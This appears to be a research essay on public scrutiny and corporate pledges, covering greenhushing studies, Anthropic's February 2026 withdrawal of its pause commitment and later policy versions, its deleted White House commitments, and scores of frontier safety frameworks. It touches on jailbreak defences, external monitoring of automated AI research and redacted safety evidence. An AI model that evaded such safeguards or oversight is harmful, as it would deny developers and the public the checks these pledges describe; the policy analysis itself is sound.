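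Fear of looking hypocritical explains this pattern better than a general cutback in publicity, which should not depend on what kind of trouble the company is in. Carlos and Lewis also found that the threat of hypocrisy was greater for companies with strong environmental reputations, and where the audience understood and valued the certification. Companies would normally have the most reason to advertise their certification under these conditions.

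Silence of this kind might do wider harm. An LSE Business Review article based on the study argues that companies copy one another's good practices, so a company that hides its own reduces the pressure on others to follow. It warns campaigners that their monitoring could stifle the practices they want to encourage. In the Alliance for Research on Corporate Sustainability's *Green hush*, Lewis adds that practices spread widely when a prominent company such as Walmart adopts them. The worry is plausible, but the study measured what certified companies publicised, not whether their rivals did less as a result.

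### How common is greenhushing?

*Greenhushing and Reputational Threat* also tests its model's prediction that publicity first rises and then falls as companies do more. The test uses data on 1,512 large listed companies between 2003 and 2022. The paper scores each company from 0 to 1 on its internal actions, using 21 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the company has committed to reducing pollution. A similar score, based on 24 questions, covers what the company reports and endorses in public.

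The simplest version of the test sorts companies into ten groups by internal action. Companies that did more also reported more, though the increases got smaller. Reporting falls at higher levels of action only when the analysis controls for how much a company had reported the year before, in which case it peaks in the sixth group.

Another version fits a curve to the data and finds a peak under every set of controls, but the peak falls at an internal score of about 0.80 with the fewest controls and 0.45 with the most. The average company scores 0.41. Greenhushing could therefore be a habit of a few very active companies or of nearly half the sample, depending on which controls are used.

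The evidence that reputation causes the silence is weaker still. At the same level of internal action, companies with no public controversies scored about 0.026 lower on public reporting than those with the worst record. The paper infers that companies with good reputations have more to lose from scrutiny, but it could equally be that companies facing controversies respond to criticism by reporting more. The difference is also not statistically significant when the analysis compares each company only with itself over time, perhaps because most companies' records barely changed.

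Some counts suggest that many companies stay quiet about their environmental work. According to Strategic CSR's *Greenhushing* (2025), a blog post that relays figures from the market research firm Connected Impact, 63 of the 100 largest listed companies in the UK under-promoted their environmental work in 2024. The firm also found 67 major American companies that did so. *Greenhushing and Reputational Threat* cites a World Economic Forum report in which nearly a quarter of 1,200 companies did not disclose their science-based emissions targets. These companies are the nearest environmental equivalent of an AI company with a private safety policy, because they set a goal and chose not to tell the public. None of the counts shows why the companies kept quiet.

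### Why scrutiny has different effects

The studies differ in how noticeable silence would have been. Marquis and Toffel note that by 2008 nearly all of the 100 largest companies in Japan and the UK published environmental reports, as did more than three-quarters of those in the United States. A large company without a report would have stood out. Nobody expects a company to advertise every certification it holds, so a company in Carlos and Lewis's study could leave one out with little risk. The silence penalty described in the pledge example was therefore probably higher for environmental reports than for certifications.

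The companies also faced different accusations. A utility that critics might accuse of exaggerating its emissions cuts can protect itself by reporting accurate figures. Accuracy does not help a certified company in a pollution scandal, because its certification is already genuine. Critics object to the contrast between the certification and the scandal, which the company can remove quickly only by not mentioning the certification.

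Independent records also matter. A federal regulator had the utilities' fuel use on file, and those records could embarrass a utility that exaggerated or support one that told the truth. The greenhushing model implies that a well-run company without records to back up its claims has a reason to avoid scrutiny.

The studies suggest that scrutiny improves reporting when companies are expected to report and outsiders can check the reports. Scrutiny is more likely to silence companies when a claim is optional and critics can use it against them even if it is true. No study varied these conditions while holding everything else constant, so this is an inference from comparing quite different studies.

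### Keeping quiet is not the same as giving up

A company that greenhushes continues its environmental work but says less about it. The certified companies in Carlos and Lewis's study still belonged to the index when they stopped mentioning it, and a utility that understated its emissions cuts had still made them. The public loses information and other companies may lose an example to follow, but the environment still benefits, which it would not if the company abandoned the work.

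These studies measure what companies report, so they can't show that criticism causes companies to abandon their goals. Companies counted as greenhushing are sometimes doing more than they disclose, so the count is not evidence that criticism makes companies behave worse.

Companies can go quiet about their environmental efforts for the same reason that they abandon them. Kim and Lyon found that utilities in deregulated markets understated their emissions cuts, and they cite separate research that found deregulation led companies to invest less in expensive pollution controls. A utility under pressure from investors might therefore keep quiet about its environmental spending, reduce it, or do both. Outsiders who noticed only the silence would not know whether the utility had also cut its spending.

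Keeping an emissions target private could also make it easier to abandon later. The company can drop it without penalty because nobody outside knows it existed. How much this matters depends on whether outsiders track published targets. The media ignored nearly all the missed targets in Lu's study, so many companies could have abandoned a public target with almost as little penalty as a private one.

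Safety pledges blur the distinction between going quiet and abandoning the conduct. If an AI company deletes its promise to test every model for dangerous capabilities, outsiders cannot tell at the time whether it has also stopped testing. Even if the tests continue, the company has freed itself from a pledge that was supposed to bind it in the future, and it can now stop testing whenever it likes, whereas a company that stops advertising a certification gains no such freedom.

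### Fear of hypocrisy and fear of political attack

Some companies keep quiet because they fear being called hypocrites, while others worry about people who oppose the goal. Uldam, in *Sustainability in the age of disinformation*, describes companies caught between accusations of greenwashing and the label "woke". Cherepanova (2025), in *Strategic Silence or Ethical Evasion?*, also notes that sustainability initiatives can provoke political backlash.

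Political hostility threatens a company's climate work more directly than accusations of hypocrisy do. A company accused of hypocrisy can respond by improving its conduct until it matches its claims. This doesn't work against a critic who thinks the company shouldn't have climate goals, and who may be more annoyed if the company proves it has met them. The company can avoid this critic's attack by keeping quiet about the work, but if the critic finds out anyway, only giving up the work will help.

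If companies fear charges of hypocrisy, we would expect them to go quiet after a scandal that contradicts their claims, as Carlos and Lewis found. If they fear political attack, we would expect companies with clean records to go quiet too, and the timing to follow elections and changes in government policy. Strategic CSR suggests that government is behind the recent American silence. That may be right, but Connected Impact's British figure is also high, so American politics is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

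Investors can object to a goal just because it costs money. Kim and Lyon used this to explain why some utilities understated their emissions cuts, and in that case environmental scrutiny partly counteracted the understatement. When a company hides good conduct from people who dislike it, critics who want accurate reports can make hiding less attractive. So if a company goes quiet while campaigners are watching it, the campaigners may not be the cause.

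### What carries over to AI pledges

The emissions registry had much in common with AI companies' pledges to governments. Joining was voluntary, and the government deliberately kept the rules loose so that many companies would take part. Consultants advised companies that voluntary cuts might delay regulation. A utility could report on its whole business or on individual projects, and choose its own baseline. Given that freedom, the participants as a group claimed progress they hadn't made. Pledges that let each AI developer choose its own thresholds leave similar room for flattering descriptions.

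Carlos and Lewis's findings about hypocrisy probably apply to developers too. If so, a developer with a strong reputation for safety will be more nervous about a well-known safety pledge than one without, especially after an incident that appears to contradict it. Criticism would then put the most pressure on the pledges of the most trusted companies.

The statistical methods used to study environmental claims don't carry over to AI companies. The nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index and three years of safety frameworks give about 27 yearly observations, while the smallest sample size given in this section is Kim and Lyon's 396. The AI companies also aren't independent of each other. They compete for the same customers and staff, and one may loosen its framework because a rival has done so. With so few cases, researchers have to rely on dates, documents and the wording of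 changes.

AI also has no common unit like a tonne of carbon dioxide. Kim and Lyon could subtract actual cuts from reported ones because the fuel records let them measure both in the same way. AI companies hold much of the evidence on whether their models have crossed a danger threshold. A developer may therefore struggle to prove that it kept a pledge, and one that broke a pledge can dispute what the threshold meant. These conditions are closer to those in which scrutiny produces silence than to those the utilities faced. European law rules out complete silence, but developers could still retreat into vagueness, which a count of published policies would not detect.

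The short history of AI pledges is a further problem. Kim and Lyon followed utilities for up to nine years, during which the technology for generating electricity changed slowly, whereas pledges about dangerous AI models have become much harder to keep in about three years. The utilities also reported emissions cuts they had already made, so reporting them honestly risked little more than embarrassment. An AI company that honours a pause commitment may have to give up revenue and let its rivals get ahead. Scrutiny that gets a company to correct a reported figure may therefore be far too weak to make it keep such a commitment.

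## Anthropic's pledge to pause, dropped in February 2026

Anthropic made its pause commitment in September 2023 and openly withdrew it on 24 February 2026. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the replacement, published a long explanation in his own name, and some of his colleagues argued with critics in public. Outsiders therefore know a good deal about why Anthropic dropped the pledge, though much of that information comes from people defending the decision.

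### What Anthropic promised

The Responsible Scaling Policy began as if-then promises. As Anthropic (2026) explains in its announcement of version 3.0, if a model passed a capability threshold, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, it would require stricter safeguards against misuse and theft of its weights. Anthropic called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level, or ASL. It defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, because the models that would need them were several generations away.

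In the 2023 text, Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if it became able to build them before it could follow the matching safety procedures. It also described the policy, in a passage GovAI quotes, as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

The pledge always had an exception, which later became broader. Version 1.0 let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help to stop it. Version 2.0, of October 2024, had a much broader exception in a footnote to section 7.1.7. If another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards. It would then have to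 acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and invest significantly in arguing for regulation to the US government. GovAI concludes that every commitment in the old policy was conditional in principle. But many readers thought the pause commitment was binding, and GovAI faults Anthropic for not correcting them.

Anthropic had loosened smaller promises before. When it published version 2.0, it admitted falling short of the letter of version 1.0 in a few places. It had finished one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline, and it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the required safety margin. The new version extended the deadline to six months and replaced the fixed margin with a more general requirement. Anthropic argued that rushing tests made them worse, which is reasonable. Still, it loosened a precise promise after a trivial breach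 that it had reported itself.

Anthropic revised the policy twice more in 2025, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). In March it dropped a commitment to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it built models at the current one, and in May it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, but it kept the pause commitment both times.

### What version 3.0 put in its place

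Version 3.0 separates Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry from what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals. The recommendations set out what a developer should be able to show for each dangerous capability. For example, a developer whose models could do the work of large, top-tier research teams should make a strong argument that nobody, including a state-backed team or its own staff, could use or steal the models to cause a catastrophe, and that the models themselves are unlikely to cause one. Anthropic commits to promoting these recommendations, but doesn't commit to following them if other developers don't.

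Its unconditional commitments are more modest. It will maintain the ASL-3 protections already in place against chemical and biological weapons, or stronger ones. These include classifiers (programs that detect and block dangerous content), access controls and security measures. The old policy presented protecting model weights from theft by state-level attackers as a future requirement, but the new one makes it a recommendation to the industry.

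Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap lists public goals for the coming months and years. One was to build an internal system that finds jailbreaks, which are ways of tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards, at least as well as all the outside participants in Anthropic's bug bounty combined. Anthropic reports on its own progress and accepts that falling short would reflect poorly on it, but it states that the goals are not hard commitments, so missing one would not breach a pledge.

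Every three to six months, Anthropic also publishes a Risk Report on its public models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks. The report describes the models' abilities and safeguards, assesses the overall risk, and explains why the company thinks the benefits justify it. If Anthropic defends a decision to go ahead partly on the grounds that other companies' models already pose similar risks, it must compare its safeguards with theirs and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. If this argument is a major part of the justification, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must approve the report. An outside reviewer has to examine a report only if it covers models past the threshold for automating AI research and the public version leaves out important information.

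Anthropic kept some conditional promises to delay, which appear in an appendix about competitors. They apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those past the same research threshold. The table compares these promises with the old policy.

| Situation if safeguards fall short | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a significant lead | Pause | Delay until it has a strong safety argument or loses the lead |
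| All close rivals can show strong safeguards | Pause | Match or exceed their safeguards, delaying if necessary |
| A close rival lacks equivalent safeguards | May lower its own, but must acknowledge the risk and press for regulation | No duty to delay, but must explain the decision in a Risk Report |

Anthropic evidently expects the situation in the last row, where the two versions differ less than the loss of the pause commitment suggests. The biggest change is the starting point. According to GovAI, Anthropic used to start from a high level of safeguards and could lower them if rivals did not keep up. It now starts from a lower level and goes higher only if rivals do or if it has a clear lead. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz also pointed out that the old clause applied only when a rival had reached a threshold or was about to, whereas Anthropic can now cross one first.

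### The company's reasons

In its announcement, Anthropic blames a combination of three problems. One is that its thresholds proved hard to apply. Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer show that the risk is low, but passing them isn't enough to show that the risk is high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such trials end. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would help it persuade other companies and governments to act, but evidence this uncertain made a weak case.

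The company also cites a political climate that favours competitiveness over regulation, and says that some of the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve. It quotes a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable state attackers, a standard called SL5, is "currently not possible". This example is slightly misleading because, according to GovAI, the standard that Anthropic moved into its industry-wide recommendations was SL4, one level lower. Karnofsky thought that protecting model weights from state-backed attackers in time would require a pause, perhaps of years, or something with a similar effect, but he was not claiming that it was impossible.

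Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, put more weight on competition. He told TIME that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models" and that unilateral commitments made little sense with competitors "blazing ahead". He denied that the company was making a U-turn.

Karnofsky gave another reason from his own experience, which was that the old policy discouraged the company from declaring that a model had reached a dangerous threshold. He had felt enormous pressure to find that models lacked the relevant capabilities and that safeguards were on track. He didn't think this had led the company to make unreasonable calls, but he didn't want to keep working under that pressure.

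Anthropic says it could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 so loosely that compliance would have been easy, but it rejected this option because it thought doing so would undermine the spirit of the policy. In terms of the earlier pledge example, the company considered making the pledge vaguer but chose to withdraw it openly instead.

### Karnofsky's account

Karnofsky helped develop the idea of these policies with METR in 2023. He joined Anthropic full time in January 2025 and in February began pushing for what became version 3.0. He takes significant responsibility for the change and supports nearly all of it. His explanation differs slightly from the company's. He thinks the revision was mainly meant to fix design flaws, not to respond to high risk from current models or a recent discovery that regulation was unlikely. He acknowledges that people at Anthropic give different accounts of what changed,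 and thinks both his and the company's are honest.

He says a voluntary pause was never a central aim. He wanted the policies to speed up companies' work on safeguards, to give regulators practices that companies had already tried, and to build agreement about the risks. The first aim relied on fear of criticism. A company would work hard to meet a standard it had publicly associated with safety because falling short would be embarrassing.

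Karnofsky thinks this worked for ASL-3. Making Claude resistant to jailbreaks required many departments with other priorities to cooperate, and the classifiers sometimes annoyed customers by blocking harmless requests. He is convinced that Anthropic would not have achieved the same resistance without a very similar policy, but he is less sure that it was worth the effort. This is an insider's judgement with no comparison case, but it is an example of a public pledge changing what a company did.

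With ASL-4, by contrast, Anthropic's leadership saw a reasonable chance of reaching the relevant capabilities within two years, and Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have the safeguards ready by then without a pause or something close to it. Staff lost their sense of urgency. They could gamble on projects that would probably fail, or improve security bit by bit and hope that the requirement wouldn't apply soon. He concluded that a public goal motivates work best when it is ambitious but achievable. The pledge example is similar, because publicity can enforce a promise only while breaking it would be worse for whoever made it than keeping it.

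Karnofsky was frustrated that people treated the policy as a "sacred cow" and saw any loosening as dishonourable. He wants people to judge changes on their merits rather than presume they are bad. He writes that he would have pushed for a "far less ambitious" first version if he had expected this reaction to revisions.

Karnofsky doesn't say that criticism led Anthropic to drop the pause commitment. He describes the revision as long and laborious, and wishes it had happened much faster. If the prospect of criticism affected the revision, it more likely slowed it than caused it. It may also have kept Anthropic from waiting longer. Karnofsky considered leaving the old policy in place until the company had to invoke its competitor clause, but decided that a last-minute change would send a much worse signal than a principled revision.

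Karnofsky does imply that harsh reactions to revisions discourage ambitious pledges. In the pledge example, a higher exit penalty has this effect on a company that doesn't yet know what keeping its promise will require. Karnofsky helped design the original policies, so his statement is direct testimony that the effect exists. But he was speaking about a hypothetical, as an official defending an unpopular decision. He did not work at Anthropic in 2023, so he can tell us what he would have recommended but not what the company would have published.

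His current views also support this. He now favours fewer commitments in areas where a company can't foresee what they will require, and wants companies to compete on the quality of their Risk Reports and Roadmaps instead of on the wording of their policies. But the lesson he draws is mainly about rigidity. A company that had promised security it couldn't deliver might have become more cautious about making promises even if no one had criticised it.

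Outsiders could also have contributed less directly, by treating the policy as a set of hard unilateral commitments. Karnofsky hadn't expected them to read it that way, and he complains about the requirements people thought it imposed. If everyone had treated the thresholds as provisional, Anthropic could have adjusted them more easily and might not have needed to abandon the structure. Mowshowitz found this argument exasperating. In his view, the policy was enforced by the anger that follows a broken promise, so Anthropic could hardly complain about that anger.

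A less ambitious first version that kept ASL-3 and stated prominently that any pause depended on what rivals did would have left out little that Anthropic turned out to be willing to honour. METR's original proposal for these policies had suggested such an escape clause. Habryka, another critic, made a similar point: if the pledge was conditional on other companies' behaviour, the policy could have said so directly. Greater fear of criticism in 2023 might then have produced a more accurate pledge. But it might also have produced none, leaving rivals with no policy to imitate. Anthropic notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its own.

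### What staff had told outsiders

Karnofsky concedes that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. Oliver Habryka, a commentator who has followed the company closely, thinks "impression" is too weak. He says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them. Some said they were aiming for security against state-backed hackers and were ready to pause if they couldn't achieve it.

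In one public exchange, a critic complained that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause, or for how long. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic replied that the conditions were very clear, quoted the pause commitment and called such criticism lazy. After version 3.0 came out, Hubinger explained that he had only meant that the policy stated clearly where the lines were, not that Anthropic would never move them. Habryka answered that a company hasn't committed to pausing under some condition if it can change the condition at any time. Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, thought Hubinger's comment was a poor example but accepted the general complaint. He wrote that much of the first version, and many statements by staff in 2023 and 2024, had made the commitments look far more ironclad than they were. He counted himself among those who had acted poorly.

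An earlier assurance from Anthropic had also led to disappointment. Ruben Bloom recalls employees telling him in 2022 that the company was committed to not pushing the frontier of AI capabilities, and giving this as a reason to worry less about its part in the race. Others remember similar assurances, some firmer than others. Mowshowitz judged that Anthropic's models were plainly at the frontier by early 2026, and people at the company denied having promised otherwise. Habryka admits that the evidence about this assurance is mostly private, and so ambiguous to outsiders.

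When Habryka complained about the frontier episode, staff pointed to the Responsible Scaling Policy as the promise that counted. Criticism of a loose promise thus led them to rely more on a written one, which in the short run is the opposite of promising less. But it also left the company with more trust to lose when it withdrew the written promise.

It is unclear how many people relied on the pause commitment. Critics say people made career decisions because of it. The researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh said Anthropic had also used it to recruit staff who cared about safety, to dismiss critics, and to argue for voluntary commitments when governments were considering stricter rules. Thomas agreed that the policy had played some part in recruitment, though he thought the talk about not pushing the frontier had mattered more. Karnofsky suspected there was some truth in the complaint, but was surprised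 at how few specifics he had seen about who promised what and who made important plans as a result.

### Accountability without keeping the promise

Neither Habryka nor Mowshowitz argued that Anthropic should pause just because it had said it would. Habryka called the old policy obviously unworkable and thought the company should never have published it. He would like Anthropic to stop building more powerful models, but thought that stopping because of the policy would look like self-sabotage. Both still wanted the company to face some penalty. Mowshowitz argued that people had relied on the promises and that breaking them made it harder for AI companies and governments to trust one another. Leaving aside whether companies have the same duty to keep promises as people do, this is a practical argument for penalizing a company that drops a commitment, even when dropping it is the right decision.

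Mowshowitz also thanked Anthropic for announcing the change. He thought breaking a commitment officially and early showed more integrity than breaking it silently later or rewriting the policy just before a release. Almost all the mainstream coverage, he observed, described a company abandoning its core safety promise. The announcement came in the same week as Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over military use, for which he separately gave the company credit.

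Some critics objected to the substance of the change. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, repeats that the company always intended it to be "a living document". One reader replied that people had expected Anthropic to adjust the safeguards, not remove the if-then structure that had been the point of the policy. Another complained that Anthropic treated political will as something outside its influence, when its chief executive had often opened essays by disparaging the idea of a pause. Chris Painter of METR worried that without clear thresholds, the danger could rise gradually, with no single moment that sets off an alarm.

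GovAI was rather negative at first and became more positive. It saw three options for Anthropic. The company could keep the pledge and pause, which would mean falling behind, or keep the pledge and use the competitor clause, which would reward it for arguing that its own contribution to the risk was small. The third option, which GovAI preferred, was to drop the pledge, explain why and offer something else. GovAI was less troubled than some by the loss of the pause commitment, partly because it had never thought a pause likely.

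GovAI also worried that Anthropic would set its own goals, judge its own progress and decide what to redact. Other companies might cite the change as an excuse to weaken their frameworks without adding any transparency in return. GovAI thought Anthropic could have made more unconditional promises without giving up much, such as minimum staffing for its Roadmap goals or board approval before releasing models above a certain capability. It also thought that if the obstacle was that no company could act alone, Anthropic should have been pushing harder for regulation.

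### Did criticism cause the withdrawal?

The backlash of February 2026 came too late to have caused Anthropic to drop its pledge. Thomas says that early discussion of something like version 3.0 was widely accessible to staff by January 2025, and Karnofsky began his campaign for it the next month. Any criticism that influenced the decision must have come earlier. In 2023, critics complained that the pledge was unclear, that Anthropic could revise it whenever it liked, and that a voluntary pause was unrealistic. Anthropic could have met the first two complaints by making the pledge firmer. Only the third was a reason to drop it, and Karnofsky mentions it only to explain that a pause had not been his goal.

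Nobody at Anthropic has given criticism as a reason for the withdrawal. Such silence is usually weak evidence, but it is slightly stronger here because Karnofsky was willing to blame critics for other things and could have excused this decision the same way.

The other explanations are strong. Rivals were close behind, and federal regulation had stalled. Above all, the promise was about to become burdensome. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the new policy, Anthropic said that its latest model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not cross the threshold for automating the work of an entry-level researcher, but that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. If a model had crossed it, the old policy would have required Anthropic to explain in writing how it had reduced the risk of models pursuing goals of their own. Version 3.0 removed that threshold and kept only a higher one.

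Comparing Anthropic with other developers doesn't help much, because critics were watching all the leading ones. The promises it dropped are better evidence. The main ones were future requirements that it expected to be very expensive. Those it kept, such as the ASL-3 safeguards and the internal officer who oversees the policy, were mostly in place already. Anthropic also took on a new deadline that outsiders can easily check, for a public report every three to six months. If fear of being caught in a breach had driven the revision, we would expect it to have avoided such a promise, especially after missing a deadline by three days in 2024. The expense of keeping the promises explains this pattern much better than pressure from critics does.

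### After the backlash

The reaction did change some wording. On 2 April 2026 Anthropic issued version 3.1, with two clarifications that it attributed to readers' comments. One defined the threshold for automated AI research more precisely. The other made explicit that Anthropic could pause even when the policy didn't require it to. Anthropic said neither was a significant change of substance. In a stronger sentence in version 3.4, Anthropic says it "would strongly consider pausing" in other circumstances. Critics could almost never show that it had failed to consider pausing, so this restores very little of what they lost when Anthropic dropped its pledge.

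Later versions moved in both directions:

| Version | Date in 2026 | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 3.2 | 29 April | The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request outside review of Risk Reports and must approve the reviewers |
| 3.3 | 26 May | Revises the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July | Revises the automated-research threshold; requires disclosure of redactions; guarantees fully unredacted reports to at least 200 employees, no longer to all regular-clearance staff |

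The April change partly addressed GovAI's complaint that outside review would happen only under narrow conditions. Anthropic did not say whether critics had prompted it. The company has also kept listing its changes openly, and the August edition of its *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on policy revisions since the previous report.

Anthropic has met some of its Roadmap goals early. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that it completed the jailbreak-finding system on 6 October 2026, against a target of 1 January 2027. Anthropic had set the goal with "moderate confidence", and Anthropic itself judged whether it had met the goal. This gives some support to Karnofsky's view that achievable goals get work done, though it can't show what Anthropic would have built under the old policy.

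Critics were still objecting to the dropped pledge in October 2026. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, a post by Mowshowitz from that month, relays complaints about the company from Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, including one about version 3.0. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied publicly and at length, listing sacrifices the company had made for safety, such as supporting California's AI safety law and delaying a model called Mythos. The criticism had lasted at least eight months without leading Anthropic to restore the pledge, but it did oblige Amodei to defend the company's record.

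The new policy faced its hardest test in November. Version 3.4 counts the automated-research threshold as met if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress has accelerated dramatically (to double the earlier rate) for reasons that plausibly include automation. If the effective computing power behind AI grew ninefold in an ordinary year, it would grow about 81-fold in a year at double the rate.

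Anthropic had given METR extensive access to internal data so that METR could check the company's claims. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought that those models had plausibly already crossed the threshold. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, and that it looked to her as though Anthropic had already reached dramatic acceleration.

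Outsiders can't fully check either judgement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to verify, but argued that publishing the details would show other developers how to go faster.

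Five days after METR's review, Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the declaration from an amended prospectus for the company's stock market listing. Anthropic based the declaration on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. In an earlier version of the prospectus, Anthropic had warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

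Karnofsky had argued that a company can assess risk more honestly when an unwelcome finding doesn't force it to stop. He believed that declaring a threshold like this one would have required a unilateral pause or slowdown under the old policy. Under the new policy, it requires a delay only if Anthropic has a significant lead or its close rivals all have strong safeguards. Anthropic did make the declaration, as he would have predicted. But METR had just published its doubts, and a company selling shares has legal reasons to be candid with investors, so we can't tell how much the policy change contributed.

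## Pledges removed or reworded without notice

Anthropic announced the end of its pause commitment and published its reasons. Watchdogs have accused several developers, including Anthropic, of deleting or loosening other pledges without notice. A company that wants to avoid being penalized for dropping a pledge would do it this way, so if criticism leads companies to drop pledges, some of the evidence should be among these unannounced changes. But they are hard to interpret, because a web page can change by accident and the company doesn't explain a change it hasn't announced.

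### The White House commitments on Anthropic's website

Anthropic was one of the seven companies that accepted the White House commitments in July 2023. It later set up a web page to track its voluntary pledges, which listed 72 promises according to MLex's *Anthropic publishes voluntary commitments hub in effort to spur standard-setting dialogue*. The page became the company's Transparency Hub, and Anthropic said it would "continuously expand our reporting" there.

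Anthropic removed the 2023 commitments from the hub around the end of February 2025. The Midas Project noticed the removal and placed it in the week before the news broke, which was on 5 March, going by the date in Best of AI's *Anthropic quietly removes Biden-era AI policy commitments from its website* (2025). The missing promises included sharing information about AI risks across the industry and researching bias and discrimination, according to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025). OODA Loop's *Anthropic quietly removes Biden-era AI policy commitments from its website* adds that Anthropic appeared to have given no notice.

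Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied to the Midas Project's posts that the edit "isn't a change in substance", that the company was working on a fix, and that it still followed the commitments. People of Color in Tech took him to mean that the removal was unintentional, but he doesn't say that in the words it quotes.

Anthropic restored the commitments within about six months. An archived copy of its hub from Anthropic (2025), last updated on 28 August, lists them fourth among eight sets of voluntary commitments. Another copy, from Anthropic (2024), also lists them. Its heading is dated 19 November 2024, but the text describes the Anthropic Economic Index, which the company launched in February 2025. Anthropic must have edited the page after the date in its heading, so the copy could show the hub shortly before the deletion or some time after the commitments were restored.

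Anthropic restored fairly little. Each section of the hub ends with a note listing the commitments it relates to, but in both archived copies none of these notes mentions the 2023 White House commitments. A reader could see that Anthropic still acknowledged them, but not which of its practices it counted towards them.

The removal may have been political, but a mistake during a redesign is at least as plausible. President Trump had recently revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI, though he had not cancelled the companies' voluntary commitments. But pledges about AI-generated sexual images, which the Biden administration had also secured, stayed on the hub throughout, which makes a purge of everything connected with Biden less likely.

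None of these accounts mentions critics attacking Anthropic over the White House commitments before they were deleted. The criticism came afterward, and the company responded by reaffirming the pledge and restoring the text. The critics succeeded, but this was an easy test of their influence. The commitments were loosely worded and Anthropic said it was still following them, so restoring the text required almost nothing of the company.

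### Were companies keeping the White House commitments?

Listing a pledge on a website doesn't show that a company is keeping it. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues looked for public evidence from all 16 signatories, including Apple, which joined in July 2024. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators taken from the original wording. One indicator is whether a company restricts model-weight access to staff who need it.

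A company scored a point only if its own published documents showed that it met the indicator. Leaks, journalism and outside analysis did not count, nor did evidence from after 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on about 76% of them, and the whole team discussed the rest.

The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI scored highest with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, and Apple scored lowest with 13.3%. Companies did worst on securing model weights, though the paper gives two averages for this commitment, 17% in the abstract and 22.9% in the results. The gap equals the effect of giving Palantir all three points instead of none, and the paper's text and table of scores differ on which it received. Among the weak commitments the paper discusses, the next lowest was rewarding outsiders who report flaws, at 34.4%.

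Some individual indicators had hardly any takers:

| What the company should do | Companies with public evidence of it, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Help citizens understand the technology and its limits | 0 |
| Share non-public information about risks with government | 2 |
| Test its models for every type of risk listed in the commitments | 2 |
| Empower its trust and safety teams | 2 |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 or 2, depending on Palantir |

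A zero in this study means the researchers found no adequate public evidence that a company kept a commitment, not that the company broke it. Only one of the eight commitments requires companies to publish anything. Describing security measures in detail can help a thief, and a company may not have the right to disclose what it has shared with a government or a rival. A company could therefore protect its model weights as promised and still score zero.

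In 2024, MIT Technology Review asked the seven original signatories directly what they had done, and six replied. The results largely agreed with those of Wang and colleagues, so secrecy probably doesn't explain all the low scores, but the replies were brief and came from the companies themselves.

The scores can also be too generous. The average for labelling AI-generated images and audio was 92.2%, partly because companies automatically got the points if their models produced neither. Among the other eight companies, the average was 83.9%. Meta got its point for protecting children because it partners with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some child exploitation.

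Because the study describes a single date, it can't show whether any company was getting better or worse. But Anthropic had full marks in it for information sharing, one of the subjects deleted from the hub two months later, so the company was probably not trying to hide a pledge it was conspicuously failing to keep.

The study also cited Anthropic's tracking page as a model for other companies because it matched commitments with actions. The Midas Project found the deletion on that page. A signatory that never published such a page could have forgotten the White House commitments, and watchdogs would have had no deletion to find.

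### Looser wording in safety frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored the frameworks of twelve developers and considered how some had changed, including xAI's between February and August 2025 and Google DeepMind's across successive versions. It concluded that some revisions had made commitments weaker or less specific without a clear justification.

The assessment uses 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic had the highest score, 34%, and Cohere the lowest, 8%. The scores measure what each framework commits its company to do, not whether or how well the company does it.

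Most of the frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps, including pausing development. If a revision changes "will pause" to "may consider pausing", the framework still has a paragraph on pausing, so a casual reader might not notice that the promise has become almost impossible to break.

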